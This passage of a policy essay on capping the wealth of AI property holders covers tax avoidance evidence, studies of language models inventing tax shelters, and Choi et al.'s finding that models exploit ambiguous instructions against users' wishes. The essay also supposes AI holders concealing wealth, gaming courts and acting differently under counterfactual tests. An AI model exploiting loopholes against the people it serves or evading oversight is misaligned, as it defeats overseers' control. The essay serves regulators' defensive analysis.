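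A founder who owns a tenth of a company with $10 billion of profits has an economic income of $1 billion from it. If the company pays no dividend and she sells no shares, she owes no income tax on that billion. The only tax on it is her share of the company's tax, which is $210 million at the federal rate of 21 per cent. The IRS tax gap doesn't include the personal income tax she avoids, because the law allows her to avoid it.

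Some of these choices are debatable. The study assigns corporate tax to shareholders, but workers may bear part of it through lower wages, in which case the billionaires' true rate is lower. Counting rises in share prices as income would usually lower the rate further, while counting gifts to charity as a kind of tax would raise it. The finding is less worrying for a cap than it looks, though, because the founder avoids income tax by not receiving income, and a limit on holdings would count her shares every year whether she sold them or not.

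Evasion among the rich is harder to measure. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compared random IRS audits with evidence from targeted enforcement, including programmes aimed at hidden foreign accounts. The random audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through partnerships and similar businesses. After correcting for this, the study estimated that the bottom half of the population failed to report 7 per cent of its income and the top 1 per cent more than 20 per cent. About 6 percentage points of the figure for the top 1 per cent were sophisticated evasion that random audits had not detected.

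The correction requires assumptions about undetected income, and other economists, including Gerald Auten and David Splinter, assign much less of it to the top. But the study's explanation of why the rich differ is plausible. It assumes that sophisticated concealment has a fixed cost, so it pays only for people with a lot to hide. Legal planning often works the same way. If a structure costs $1 million to set up and avoids a 20 per cent tax, nobody with less than $5 million to shelter will want it. An AI that could produce the same structure for $10,000 would make it worthwhile for anyone with more than $50,000 to shelter.

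### Bunching just below a line

Economists can observe the effect of a bright line more directly by counting the people on each side of it. Without the line, incomes would be spread fairly smoothly. If crossing it is expensive, unusually many people have incomes just below it, which economists call "bunching", and unusually few have incomes just above it.

Suppose a country taxes people on their whole income, at 10 per cent if they earn less than $100,000 and 15 per cent otherwise. Someone who earns $99,999 keeps about $90,000, while someone who earns $102,000 keeps only $86,700. Nobody who understood the tax and could adjust their income would choose to earn between $100,000 and about $105,900, since they would keep more by earning just under $100,000.

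Pakistan's income tax had jumps like this. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp clusters of taxpayers just below the jumps, but also many people just above them, where earning less would have left them with more after tax. Of the people who would have been in those ranges without a jump, they estimated that about 90 per cent of wage earners and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed did not respond to it. Some probably didn't understand the tax, and others could not change their hours or pay.

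Human inertia does a surprising amount to protect bright lines, and an AI holder would have little of it. An AI that recalculated its position every day would never go a few dollars over a line by mistake. Estimates of avoidance based on human taxpayers may therefore be too low for AIs, even for AIs no better than people at inventing schemes.

Bunching just below a cap does not by itself show that the cap has failed, because an AI that obeyed by giving up a contract and stopping at $9.9 million would look the same as one that hid money or moved its computers to an associate. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Seim (2017) compared Swedish taxpayers' returns with other data on their assets and concluded that avoidance and evasion explained their response to the wealth tax better than lower saving did. Bunching below $10 million would at least show officials where to look, but a capable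 planner would know this and could stop at a less conspicuous figure, as the AI in the December example did when it reduced its measured wealth to $7.6 million.

### What a small gap would mean for a cap

An official estimate of leakage from the cap would, like HMRC's, leave out money kept through structures that officials accept as lawful. Suppose 100 AI holders have $14 million each, so that $400 million lies above the limit. Seventy surrender their excess, five hide it, five use structures that officials are challenging, and twenty use structures that officials accept.

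Officials would regard $320 million as due, because they think the last twenty holders owe nothing. They would report a gap of $40 million, or 12.5 per cent of that. The AIs would actually have kept $120 million, or 30 per cent of the excess. If the ten holders in the first two groups hired a better planner and adopted the accepted structures, the official gap would fall to zero, but the AIs would still have the $120 million.

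Low measured tax avoidance could therefore mean that standards work, that planning costs too much for most people, or that the measure omits successful planning. The first explanation has some support, because Cowx and Kerr found less avoidance after countries adopted GAARs, and HMRC's investigations of large companies bring in far more than they cost. The second fits the Pakistani evidence and the concentration of profit shifting and sophisticated evasion among those with the most to save. The third must be true to some degree because of how HMRC defines the gap. However much the cost of planning holds down avoidance, it would not protect a cap against an AI that plans cheaply.

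Officials could improve the estimate by working from the top down. Suppose data centres reported that AIs had used $50 billion of computing in a year, but the declared income and savings of AI holders and their human customers accounted for only $40 billion. The other $10 billion would suggest undeclared or relabelled wealth, even if officials had not found the structures behind it. The estimate would still miss an AI that saved through a human-owned company and spent nothing.

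### An average loss and one large breach

A tax that loses 5 per cent of what is owed still works, because the government collects the other 95 per cent and, if it needs the rest, can raise the rate slightly, for example from 20 per cent to about 21. The effect on the budget is much the same whether a million people each underpay by £100 or one company underpays by £100 million.

How a leak is distributed matters a great deal to a cap on power. Suppose 1,000 AI holders are each allowed $10 million, or $10 billion in all, and another 5 per cent, or $500 million, leaks past the cap. If the leak is spread evenly, each holder has $10.5 million and the cap has done nearly all its drafters wanted. If one holder has the whole leak, it owns $510 million, fifty-one times the limit. Random audits would probably miss that holder, and officials might then report that the cap was not leaking.

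Rare failures also add up across many holders. If each of the 1,000 had a one-in-1,000 chance of a large breach in any year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 63 per cent. At one in 100,000, it would be 1 per cent in any year but 26 per cent over thirty years.

The danger depends on how large a breach has to be before it threatens anyone. An AI with $510 million would be over the cap but far poorer than many companies. If danger began at $10 billion, a holder would have to reach a thousand times the cap, and the human associates it relied on would have a thousand times as much to steal. A legislature can leave such a margin by setting the cap well below the dangerous level. It would then need to know the most that one holder, or a group of holders with the same goals, could gather before officials noticed.

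Late detection can also do more damage under a wealth cap than under a tax. When HMRC wins a dispute after eight years, it receives the tax with interest, which leaves the Treasury roughly where it should have been. But if officials trace $500 million to an AI that has already spent it on weapons or political influence, there may be nothing left to recover, and the AI may be in a position to refuse.

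## Whether AI helps planners more than enforcers

A legislature could use AI to search a draft cap for gaps before any AI holder saw it, and an agency could use AI to search holders' reports for structures that nobody had noticed. AI might therefore help officials as much as it helps planners. Researchers have tested how well AI models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, invent, check and use loopholes.

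### Inventing schemes from the text of the law

In 2023 GPT-4, then the best-known model, could not reliably calculate ordinary taxes. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) described this failure in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* and explained why the model had got a tax question wrong in OpenAI's own livestreamed demonstration.

Two years later the same researchers published a much harder test, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). Tax lawyers rebuilt 36 known American tax strategies, 29 of them from the official list of transactions that taxpayers must report. Public descriptions omit the details needed to copy a scheme, so each strategy took at least nine hours to reconstruct, and one took 40.

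In one of the 36, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. An American pays $20 to become the beneficiary of a trust that holds the asset, and the trust then sells it for $20. The American gets his money back, but tax law carries over the foreigner's original cost, so he claims an $80 loss that he never suffered. The collection leaves out strategies that depend on doubtful valuations, so it does not test tricks such as the discount on private shares in the December example.

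The researchers gave two models the relevant extracts from the law, the starting facts and the goals, and asked for a complete strategy. An expert graded each answer from 0 to 3. A 3 required a strategy to work legally on the extracts provided, meet the goals and make basic commercial sense, but not to match the original. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of the 36, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7. Three newer models had the easier task of filling in one missing step of a known strategy, and the best got it right only slightly more than half the time.

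These scores are mediocre, even though the test was easier than real planning. Every prompt contained a set of laws that someone had already combined into a scheme, while a planner starting from the whole tax code would have to find that set first. But a planner can afford many failures. If a lawyer charges $10,000 to check each idea, finding a working scheme at o1-preview's success rate would cost about $33,000 on average, which is very little for an AI holder with $4 million above its cap.

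### The strategy that would probably lose in court

One of o1-preview's eleven successes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools money from several trusts and passes its gains and losses to the participants for tax purposes. The fund buys a straddle, a pair of financial contracts in which one "leg" gains whatever the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer has a 90 per cent share of the fund, and the legs move by $10 million:

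1. The fund disposes of the losing leg, and $9 million of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
2. The other participants put in more money, which cuts the taxpayer's share to 10 per cent.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund disposes of the winning leg, and only $1 million of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

The taxpayer reports a net loss of $8 million on a straddle that broke even. The other participants report a net gain of $8 million, so the scheme presumably needs partners who pay little tax. Congress had restricted straddles because investors took the loss in one year and deferred the gain to a later one. This strategy avoids the restriction by disposing of both legs in the same year. The researchers searched court decisions and official documents for an earlier version and found none.

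The expert gave the strategy the top grade, yet in their *Tax Notes* article Blair-Stanek and colleagues called it "probably a loser in court" and thought taxpayers would probably have to report it. Both judgements can be right, because the expert graded the strategy against the extracts in the prompt, whereas a court can apply all of tax law. The most likely obstacle seems to be the economic substance doctrine. The two legs cancel out, so the straddle hardly changes the taxpayer's economic position, and it is hard to think of a non-tax reason for changing the shares between the two sales.

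If so, a standard would have stopped a scheme that the detailed rules did not. This is modest support for backing a cap with a general anti-avoidance rule, since it rests on one scheme and a prediction about a case that nobody has brought.

The researchers also distinguish "viable" strategies, which have a reasonable basis in the law, from "correct" ones, which would survive in court. A viable strategy is generally enough to avoid penalties if the taxpayer discloses it. Many strategies on the market are viable but incorrect, and their users hope that nobody will check. Even an AI planner whose schemes were all viable but incorrect could defeat a cap if officials rarely challenged them.

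### Telling good schemes from bad ones

The models were weak at checking schemes. For each of the 36 strategies, the experts wrote a sabotaged version in which one changed step made it fail. In the trust scheme, for example, they gave a crucial power over the trust to the foreigner instead of the American, so the loss never reached the American's tax return. OpenAI's o3 called 12 of the 36 sabotaged strategies viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called 14 viable, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 viable. None of the models called any of them correct, but that isn't evidence of skill, because the experts had kept rewriting the sabotaged versions until no model did.

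The models did no better at grading complete strategies. The rank correlation between their grades and the expert's was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Claude never gave a grade of 0 and graded half the strategies higher than the expert did.

Poor checking slows both sides, but it slows officials more. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways round a cap, and 10 of them work. A checker with o3's error rates would pass nearly all of the 10 and a third of the other 990, about 340 in total. A planner whose lawyers went through the 340 in random order could expect to find a working scheme after about 31. Officials who wanted to close every gap would have to examine all 340, which at nine hours each would take about 3,060 hours, or less than two years' work for one lawyer. That is about eleven times as long as the planner's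 search, but a government could easily pay for it.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, came closest to testing this kind of official review. They had lawyers plant a serious flaw in existing legislation, such as a slightly narrower definition that looked unremarkable but exempted harmful conduct from a prohibition. They asked six models to review the altered text as if for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the country's federal laws. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw 10 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, so its true rate could be close to zero. The worst, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 1.85 per cent. Each text had only one accepted answer, so a model that found a different, genuine flaw got no credit.

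The models probably did worse here than on the tax strategies because nobody told them what an exploiter would want. With a food safety law, a reviewer has to imagine many possible abuses. Scanning a wealth cap may be closer to the easier tax test, because the reviewer already knows the planner wants to control more than $10 million while appearing to own less.

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports the same weakness. OpenAI's GPT-4o detected a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods. The paper recommends using language models to translate statutes into formal rules and conventional logic software to check them.

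### Searching law written as code

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles built a system of this kind for *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025). They translated about a dozen American, European and Bermudan legal sources into computer code and gave the program an American company with a valuable patent. The program could create subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer it. It tried thousands of combinations and calculated the tax on each.

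Every complete structure earned the same revenue from customers, so large differences in after-tax profit had to come from the law. When the structures were ranked by profit, the results formed sharp steps instead of a smooth line. The most profitable group used two Dutch provisions on dealings with low-tax places such as Bermuda an average of almost three times per structure, while every other group averaged less than one use.

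A second program then looked for what the best structures had in common. It found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it on to the others. This is the core of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich. The description caught about 67 per cent of the structures the researchers had classed as avoidance, and about 83 per cent of the structures it picked out really belonged to that class. (The study labels the 67 per cent figure "specificity", but its other scores add up only if that is the share caught.)

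Fratrič and colleagues showed that a search can recover a famous scheme from laws that people had chosen and coded with that scheme in mind, but they did not find a previously unknown one. They describe translating law into code as the main bottleneck, because even larger language models were not good enough at it. A cap's fixed definitions would make that translation easier.

Officials could use the method before anyone breaks the cap. They could list many structures that give an AI the use of the same $14 million of resources and calculate its measured wealth under each. In the December example, the contract for the computers would lower measured wealth by $3 million without reducing computing power, which would point to the faulty definition. An AI holder could find the same fault with the same calculation and not report it.

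### Whether models use loopholes without being told to

Skill at finding loopholes matters less if AI holders don't use them. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's request but did not tell them to look for loopholes. In one experiment, the model had to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. In a separate test it always predicted that the user wanted more than one, so it had not misunderstood the request.

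The amount at stake made little difference. Models that gave away one object out of ten also gave away one out of 10,000. They also treated cheap objects much like expensive ones, whereas a person might be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars. An AI holder that behaved like Llama would use a gap that saved it $10 as readily as one that saved it $1 million.

Another experiment used ambiguous tax rules. Suppose the law charges 30 per cent to anyone who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and 10 per cent to everyone else. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated owes 30 per cent if a donation is enough by itself, but 10 per cent if the higher rate applies only to Texans. The researchers also ran each case with the two rates swapped, so a model could get the lower rate both times only by changing its reading of the same sentence. The larger models did this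 more often than chance would explain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it most, though far from every time.

The tax result is hard to interpret because many models predicted that the government would want people to pay the lower rate, sometimes arguing that high taxes reduce revenue. Those models saw no conflict between what the government wanted and paying less. In a similar test with ambiguous rules for a card game, the larger models correctly predicted that the opponent wanted them to score fewer points, and Claude still exploited the ambiguity most.

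The models in these experiments were in a position similar to that of an AI holder that wants more wealth and has a duty to obey a cap. The results give some hope, because the models differed a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away more than one object in the first experiment, and a group of models trained to reason at length mostly did not exploit loopholes. But Claude's behaviour in the other tests shows that restraint with one kind of ambiguity does not guarantee restraint with another. The models also answered each question once and faced no punishment, while an AI holder could lose property if a court ruled against it.

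All these scores are probably out of date, because Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding software flaws led Schneier to worry about tax loopholes, is newer than any model in these tests. There is less recent evidence on tax itself. *TaxPraBen* (2026) tests models on Chinese tax practice with 14 datasets and about 7,300 samples. It argues that earlier tests overstated models' practical abilities by concentrating on language and neglecting structured work. Chinese models did better on Chinese tax terms and policies, which suggests that a country's officials may need a model trained on their own law, and that a planner who works across several countries needs one trained on all of them.

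### The advantage of searching first

A planner needs to find only one gap in a cap, and officials have to close them all, but officials can search a draft before it becomes law. Suppose a draft cap contains 20 gaps, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them, independently of the other side. Officials search first and close the gaps they find, so the planner has to find one they missed.

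| Chance that each side finds a given gap | Chance that the planner finds at least one gap officials missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |

Equal progress therefore helps the officials, even though the planner needs only one success, because the officials' skill affects the outcome more than the planner's. If officials find 90 per cent of gaps and only the planner improves to 99 per cent, its chance of success rises from 85 to 88 per cent, whereas if only the officials improve to 99 per cent, it falls to 17 per cent. Officials would do better still if both sides used the same model, since the planner would tend to miss the same gaps they did.

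*Shelter Check* (2022), an earlier article by Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, proposed software for this purpose. Congress would use it to scan tax bills, the tax authority to scan regulations, and judges' clerks to scan draft opinions. The software might have caught a problem in a 1974 ruling, in which the US tax authority decided that a company that paid for shares with its own shares had a tax cost of zero in what it received. A low tax cost normally hurts a taxpayer because it increases the gain on a later sale.

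Advisers at the accounting firm PwC saw another use for the ruling. If an American company's foreign subsidiary bought American shares, the parent owed tax on an amount that depended on what the shares cost. Under PwC's plan, the foreign subsidiary gave its own shares and its spare cash to a new American subsidiary in exchange for that subsidiary's shares. The ruling supposedly set the cost of the new subsidiary's shares at zero, so the cash reached the United States untaxed. The authority revoked the ruling in 2006, 32 years after issuing it.

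Scanning a draft against existing law takes far less computing than searching the whole law. With 100,000 existing legal authorities, one new authority creates 100,000 pairs to check, against almost 5 billion among the existing ones. But a planner attacking the cap would have the same new pairs to search, so the officials' advantage would come from going first. They would also have to keep scanning, because a later change to trust law could open a gap in the cap, and its drafters might never have thought about AI holders.

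### Data and compulsory disclosure

Officials have information that planners lack. When the *Shelter Check* article appeared in 2022, the US tax authority was already using machine learning to look for suspicious patterns in its data. Each year it received 261 million tax returns and 4.6 billion reports from employers, banks and others. Strict confidentiality laws bar most outsiders from seeing these records. An agency enforcing a cap could receive similar reports from banks and data centres, and better AI would let it learn more from them.

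This method usually finds a scheme only after enough people have used it, which may take years. A planner can also learn to make its transactions look ordinary. Bhattacharya (2025) showed this in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, which set two AI agents against each other. A planner proposed transactions that would lower both tax and suspicion, and an auditor wrote patterns to detect them. They worked on a known shelter called iBOB, which inflates the recorded cost of an asset to reduce the taxable gain when the owner sells it. The planner consistently found iBOB transactions, including variants more effective than those already known. The auditor's patterns grew more precise in response, and the advantage shifted repeatedly between avoidance and enforcement.

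Officials can also compel disclosure. In the *Shelter Check* article, Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed requiring taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI tools unavailable to the general public. They feared that a large accounting firm would build a private version first and use it quietly for its best clients. But the model that later devised the common trust fund strategy for them powered a public version of ChatGPT, so the rule would not have required a taxpayer who found the strategy through ChatGPT to report it.

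A large AI holder should therefore have to report its own schemes regardless of what tool it used to devise them. AI could help officials read the reports, which might prevent a backlog like the one British tax officials built up.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 strategies with researchers at the US tax authority, published only five, and offered the rest to others who want to fight tax abuse. This helps officials a little, but it can't keep planners from building a similar collection, because the strategies came from public sources.

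### Who can act on what they find

An AI holder can use a gap the day it discovers it, but officials who discover one have to wait for a legislature to amend the law, an agency to issue new definitions or a court to decide a case. In Bhattacharya's simulation, the auditor could respond with a new pattern without such a wait.

Suppose officials take 180 days to close each gap after an AI holder starts using it, and the holder takes one day to move to the next. The holder is outside the cap for 180 of every 181 days. If officials cut their response to ten days, the holder is still outside it for ten of every eleven. The faster response helps mainly because it uses up the gaps sooner. With 200 gaps, the holder runs out after 99 years at the slower pace and after six years at the faster one.

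That result assumes that repairs open no new gaps. If every two repairs opened one new gap on average, the six years would become twelve, and if every repair opened one, the contest would never end. Scanning would help most by reducing the number of new gaps, because officials could check every amendment before issuing it.

| Advantage | Who has it | Effect of better AI | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
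| Finding one usable gap | Planner | Large | Almost nothing |
| Moving to a new structure | Planner | Large | Associates willing to take part |
| Scanning drafts | Officials | Large | Legislators willing to amend them |
| Searching private reports | Officials | Large | Staff to challenge what they find |
| Compelling disclosure | Officials | Moderate | Penalties that deter silence |
| Changing the law | Officials | Small | Votes, consultation and time |

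Sadler and Sherburn give an example of how long a hidden flaw can last and how slowly institutions can repair the damage. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017, several politicians turned out to be citizens of other countries, often without knowing it, because foreign laws had made them citizens. The deputy prime minister had to leave Parliament, the government risked losing its majority, and the crisis took about 18 months to resolve. The case did not involve computers, and a faster search would not have shortened the by-elections.

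A planner might also slow institutions down on purpose. *Human Indignity* (2018) predicted that a superintelligent AI in charge of a company could flood the courts with frivolous lawsuits. AI could help courts sort these claims, but judges would still have to hear the serious ones, and a capable planner could make many frivolous claims look serious.

For these reasons AI probably helps planners more at first, even if officials have equally good models. Officials would gain from AI mostly before a law takes effect, and a government that did not use it to scan its drafts would lose that benefit. Once the cap was in force, much would depend on whether the AI holder had to wait for officials, as it would under a closed list of permitted assets, or could keep its wealth while they decided what to do.

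## Whether a purpose test can bind an AI planner

A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) partly makes up for officials' slowness by letting them cancel schemes that nobody foresaw. But legislatures and judges developed such rules for people and the companies they run. To use one against an AI holder, officials would have to prove what the AI was trying to do, and the AI might predict the judge's ruling better than they could.

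### Whose purpose counts

A court that wants to know why a company did something can question its directors and read their emails. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that legal systems have relied on human officeholders for two thousand years. Companies, Hindu idols and even rivers have had legal personality, but they have acted through people whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI holder that does its own planning may have no such officeholder.

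The purposes of any other people involved don't help much. In the December example, the AI transfers $3 million of computers to an associate's company and keeps the use of them. The associate may only want a fee, and the developer may have trained the AI to run a profitable business and never thought about the cap. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) raises a similar problem: if someone hands a controversial decision to an AI to escape responsibility, it is unclear whether a court should examine the person's mental state or the model's.

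*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) treats AI programs as technologies and holds the people who use them responsible. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also attributes an AI's conduct to the humans it acts for. Either approach would suit an A-corp with human owners, but an AI holder owns property and trades on its own account, so there may be nobody else to hold responsible. Both articles are more useful on how courts decide what someone intended.

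### Motive and outward facts

A test of actual motive has to define what counts as a motive in a machine. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a definition by the legal philosopher Duff, in which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Suppose a developer rewards a simple "model-free" AI for staying under the cap, and after many trials it learns to pay next year's electricity bill every December. The reward arguably gives it a desire, and the learned habit is something like a belief. But a model-free AI learns which actions bring rewards without forming any picture of how the world works, so it doesn't know that paying early lowers its measured wealth. It is therefore doubtful that the AI intends to avoid the cap.

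A sophisticated planner would have such a picture, but a court could still struggle to establish its motive. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reports Lagioia and Sartor's conclusion that an AI programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions could have the mental state a crime requires. A court could perhaps read those intentions in the program. But developers train modern systems instead of programming intentions into them, and Gervais and Nay note that even the designers can't see how these systems reach decisions. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why it acted.

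*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes examining a system's objective function, the mathematical definition of what it is optimised to achieve. This would expose an AI whose developer had rewarded it for defeating the cap, but would reveal little about one that had learned simply to make money and then worked out that the cap limited its earnings.

Courts can avoid these problems by inferring purpose from outward facts, and Gervais and Nay show that they often do. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court looked at what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed and rejected the excuse. Courts also convict companies of crimes, although companies have no minds.

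*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. Participants were evenly split on whether a human's mental state is a fact to discover or whatever best explains the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred an approach based on behaviour, though many remained sceptical that AIs have mental states.

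Australia's Part IVA infers purpose from listed outward facts, so it would be easier to apply to an AI than a test of what the AI really wanted. A judge can examine the timing, form and financial effects of a transfer without deciding whether the AI has intentions.

Ayres and Balkin would go further and presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption is too broad for a cap. An AI that pays for further training foreseeably lowers its measured wealth, since it spends cash on something that doesn't count toward the cap, but the same is true of almost any ordinary expense.

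Ayres and Balkin also argue that the usual reasons for testing actual mental states don't apply to AIs. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker understood the fear he was causing, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that today's AI programs have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves out of fear. This reply is less convincing for AIs that own property, because the legislature would have given them property so that they would trade, and an AI that feared losing it over an innocent purchase might trade less.

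A better test is whether the AI would have done the same thing without the cap. The High Court had to make a similar comparison in *PepsiCo*, but it could only consider what the companies might reasonably have done. Officials might be able to run a copy of an AI on the same facts, with and without the cap. If it transferred its computers in 90 of 100 runs with the cap and in 5 of 100 without it, the cap almost certainly caused the transfer, whether or not machines have intentions. If the figures were 90 and 85, the AI probably had an ordinary reason for the transfer.

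To run the test, officials would need the exact model and the information it had at the time. A capable planner might also recognise the test and behave differently, so officials could use the result to support the outward facts but should not use it in place of them.

### Planning for the judge

A planner that predicts judges well can treat a general anti-avoidance rule as one more requirement to satisfy. *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law* (Choi 2022) notes that already, human promoters often design modern shelters to satisfy the economic substance doctrine as well as the text of the tax code. The doctrine has also become easier to plan for because judges and then Congress turned a broad requirement into a specific two-part test.

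Choi's main example is Black & Decker, which put $561 million of cash and about $560 million of likely future costs into a new company, sold the company for $1 million, and claimed a tax loss of about $560 million. At one stage of the case, it conceded that avoiding tax had been its only motive. Choi points out that other taxpayers could learn from this and take more care to have a plausible business reason.

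A superhuman planner could search thousands of arrangements for one that lowered its measured wealth and also, say, reduced its cooling costs, so it wouldn't have to invent a reason for choosing it. It could also move to a country whose courts it could predict. *Regulating Tax Avoidance Driven by AI Neural Networks* (Parsons, Marais and Hattingh, 2024) assesses general anti-avoidance rules against this kind of planning and emphasises the need for international coordination.

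Still, if judges look past the paperwork, the planner has to change what it really owns or controls. Suppose a $10 million cap counts only property to which an AI has legal title. An AI with $9 million in cash and $3 million of computers is $2 million over the cap. The computers will last five years and provide service of equal value each year.

The AI could give the computers to an associate's company in return for exclusive use until they wear out, but it expects a court to cancel this arrangement. So it sells them to an independent data centre that can cool them more cheaply, and keeps the right to two-thirds of their time for three years. That right covers two-fifths of the computers' total use and is worth $1.2 million, so the data centre pays the other $1.8 million in cash.

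| Arrangement | Measured net assets | Value of use outside the measure | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the computers | $12 million | None | Nothing to cancel |
| Transfer them to an associate and keep exclusive use | $9 million | $3 million | Cancelled |
| Sell them to the data centre and keep part-time use | $10.8 million | $1.2 million | Probably allowed |

The sale leaves the AI $800,000 over the cap, and it must give up the excess. It also loses a third of the computers' time at once and the rest after three years. The GAAR has reduced the value outside the measure by 60 per cent without any official challenging anything.

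This outcome is enough if the legislature wanted only to keep important machines in human hands, but if it wanted to limit the resources an AI can direct, $1.2 million still escapes the cap. The AI could also spend the $1.8 million on more computers and sell those in the same way. After four rounds in all, only about $390,000 of the original $3 million would still count. However, such a series would look contrived, and a court could treat it as one plan, much as British judges did with the two steps in *Furniss*. To avoid that, the AI would have to stop while each sale still looked like ordinary business.

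A real change can also defeat a law's purpose. Choi gives the example of corporate inversions, in which a foreign company in a low-tax country bought an American one so that the group could shift profits abroad. These were real takeovers, usually with a plausible business reason, so the courts' anti-abuse doctrines could not stop them. The US Treasury had to reduce their benefits with new guidance and regulations. An AI holder might similarly make an irrevocable gift to another AI with the same goals, which would change who owned the money but not the ends it served.

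### What is normal between AIs

Words such as "reasonable" and "abusive" get much of their meaning from what business people usually do. Choi shows how heavily tax law depends on this shared sense of what is normal. A common definition of a tax shelter is an arrangement that complies with the words of a statute but not its purpose, and he argues that many widely accepted arrangements also fit this definition.

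A business can pay January's rent in December, for example, and deduct it a year earlier. We have little evidence of what Congress thought about this when it wrote the rules more than a century ago, but the courts have long allowed it. Two companies can also merge tax-free under a new parent by using a provision written mainly for people starting a company. Congress probably foresaw neither these arrangements nor Black & Decker's loss, yet tax experts accept the arrangements and mostly regard the loss as abusive. Choi concludes that the real difference lies in the "normative preferences of tax experts".

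Sometimes the experts disagree. The computer company Compaq bought shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum for $887.6 million, just before a dividend, and immediately sold them back without the dividend for $868.4 million. It received a $22.5 million dividend, paid $3.4 million of Dutch tax on it, and spent $1.5 million on the transaction. Before US tax, it lost about $1.6 million. A US tax credit for the Dutch tax turned this into a gain of $1.25 million.

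The tax scholar Shannon McCormack concluded from the credit's purpose that Compaq was entitled to it. Other scholars thought the deal was pure waste, since Compaq had spent $1.5 million to move a tax credit from people who couldn't use it. An appeal court sided with Compaq. Choi suspects that Congress never anticipated such a deal, in which case researching Congress's purpose would not settle the dispute.

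Judges applying a cap would have the same difficulty without an established group of experts to guide them. In the December example, the AI orders the next year's electricity on 31 December to lower its measured wealth. A judge used to tax cases might find this as ordinary as paying rent early, even though it undermines the cap.

Trade between AIs would make human experience even less useful. AI holders could lease computers to each other for one minute at a time, with automatic renewal, so that nobody ever has a long-term right to them. A human business wouldn't bother, because the paperwork would cost more than the arrangement saved. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful at an AI's speed or scale, and that legislators generally didn't design existing laws for the small decisions of billions of AI agents.

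If a thousand AIs each renewed one such lease every minute, they would make about 4.2 billion leases in the eight years that a final ruling on avoidance can take. By then, one-minute leases might be the most common contract in the market. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues cite research on how jurors judge whether skipping a precaution was careless. The jurors gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and so did language models. If judges assess avoidance similarly, planners could make a scheme look reasonable by using it often.

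One proposal discussed in the proceedings would treat an AI's conduct as unreasonable if it caused injuries more often than the average for all humans and AIs doing the same activity. Officials can count injuries, so this might work for accidents. The test would not protect a wealth cap, because if every holder avoided the cap equally, none would be worse than average.

A judge would do better to compare the arrangement with the cap's purpose. If the statute says that the cap limits the resources an AI can direct towards its own goals, an AI that uses computers all year through successive one-minute leases defeats that purpose, however common such leases are. Canada's general anti-avoidance rule already requires this comparison. Britain's double reasonableness test seems riskier in a market that AIs dominate, because their arrangements could become common practice, although that would help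 a holder only if officials had accepted the practice.

Even a written purpose won't settle every case. Two AIs might merge for a week and then split in different proportions, and the statute might not indicate who owned what. A cap with one stated aim should produce fewer such cases than a tax code, which many legislatures have written through compromise.

For the remaining cases, Choi proposes dividing the work between officials and courts. Officials would choose the best policy when they issue guidance, because taxpayers can read it before they act. Courts, which judge completed transactions, would mainly apply the rebuttable presumptions he had already proposed. Under a cap, an agency could publish how it would treat each new type of AI contract, while courts would presume that an AI still owned any property it had given away but continued to use.

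Choi's proposal relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine that required American courts to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so a US legislature would now need to give the agency this power expressly.

### AIs that follow the law's purpose

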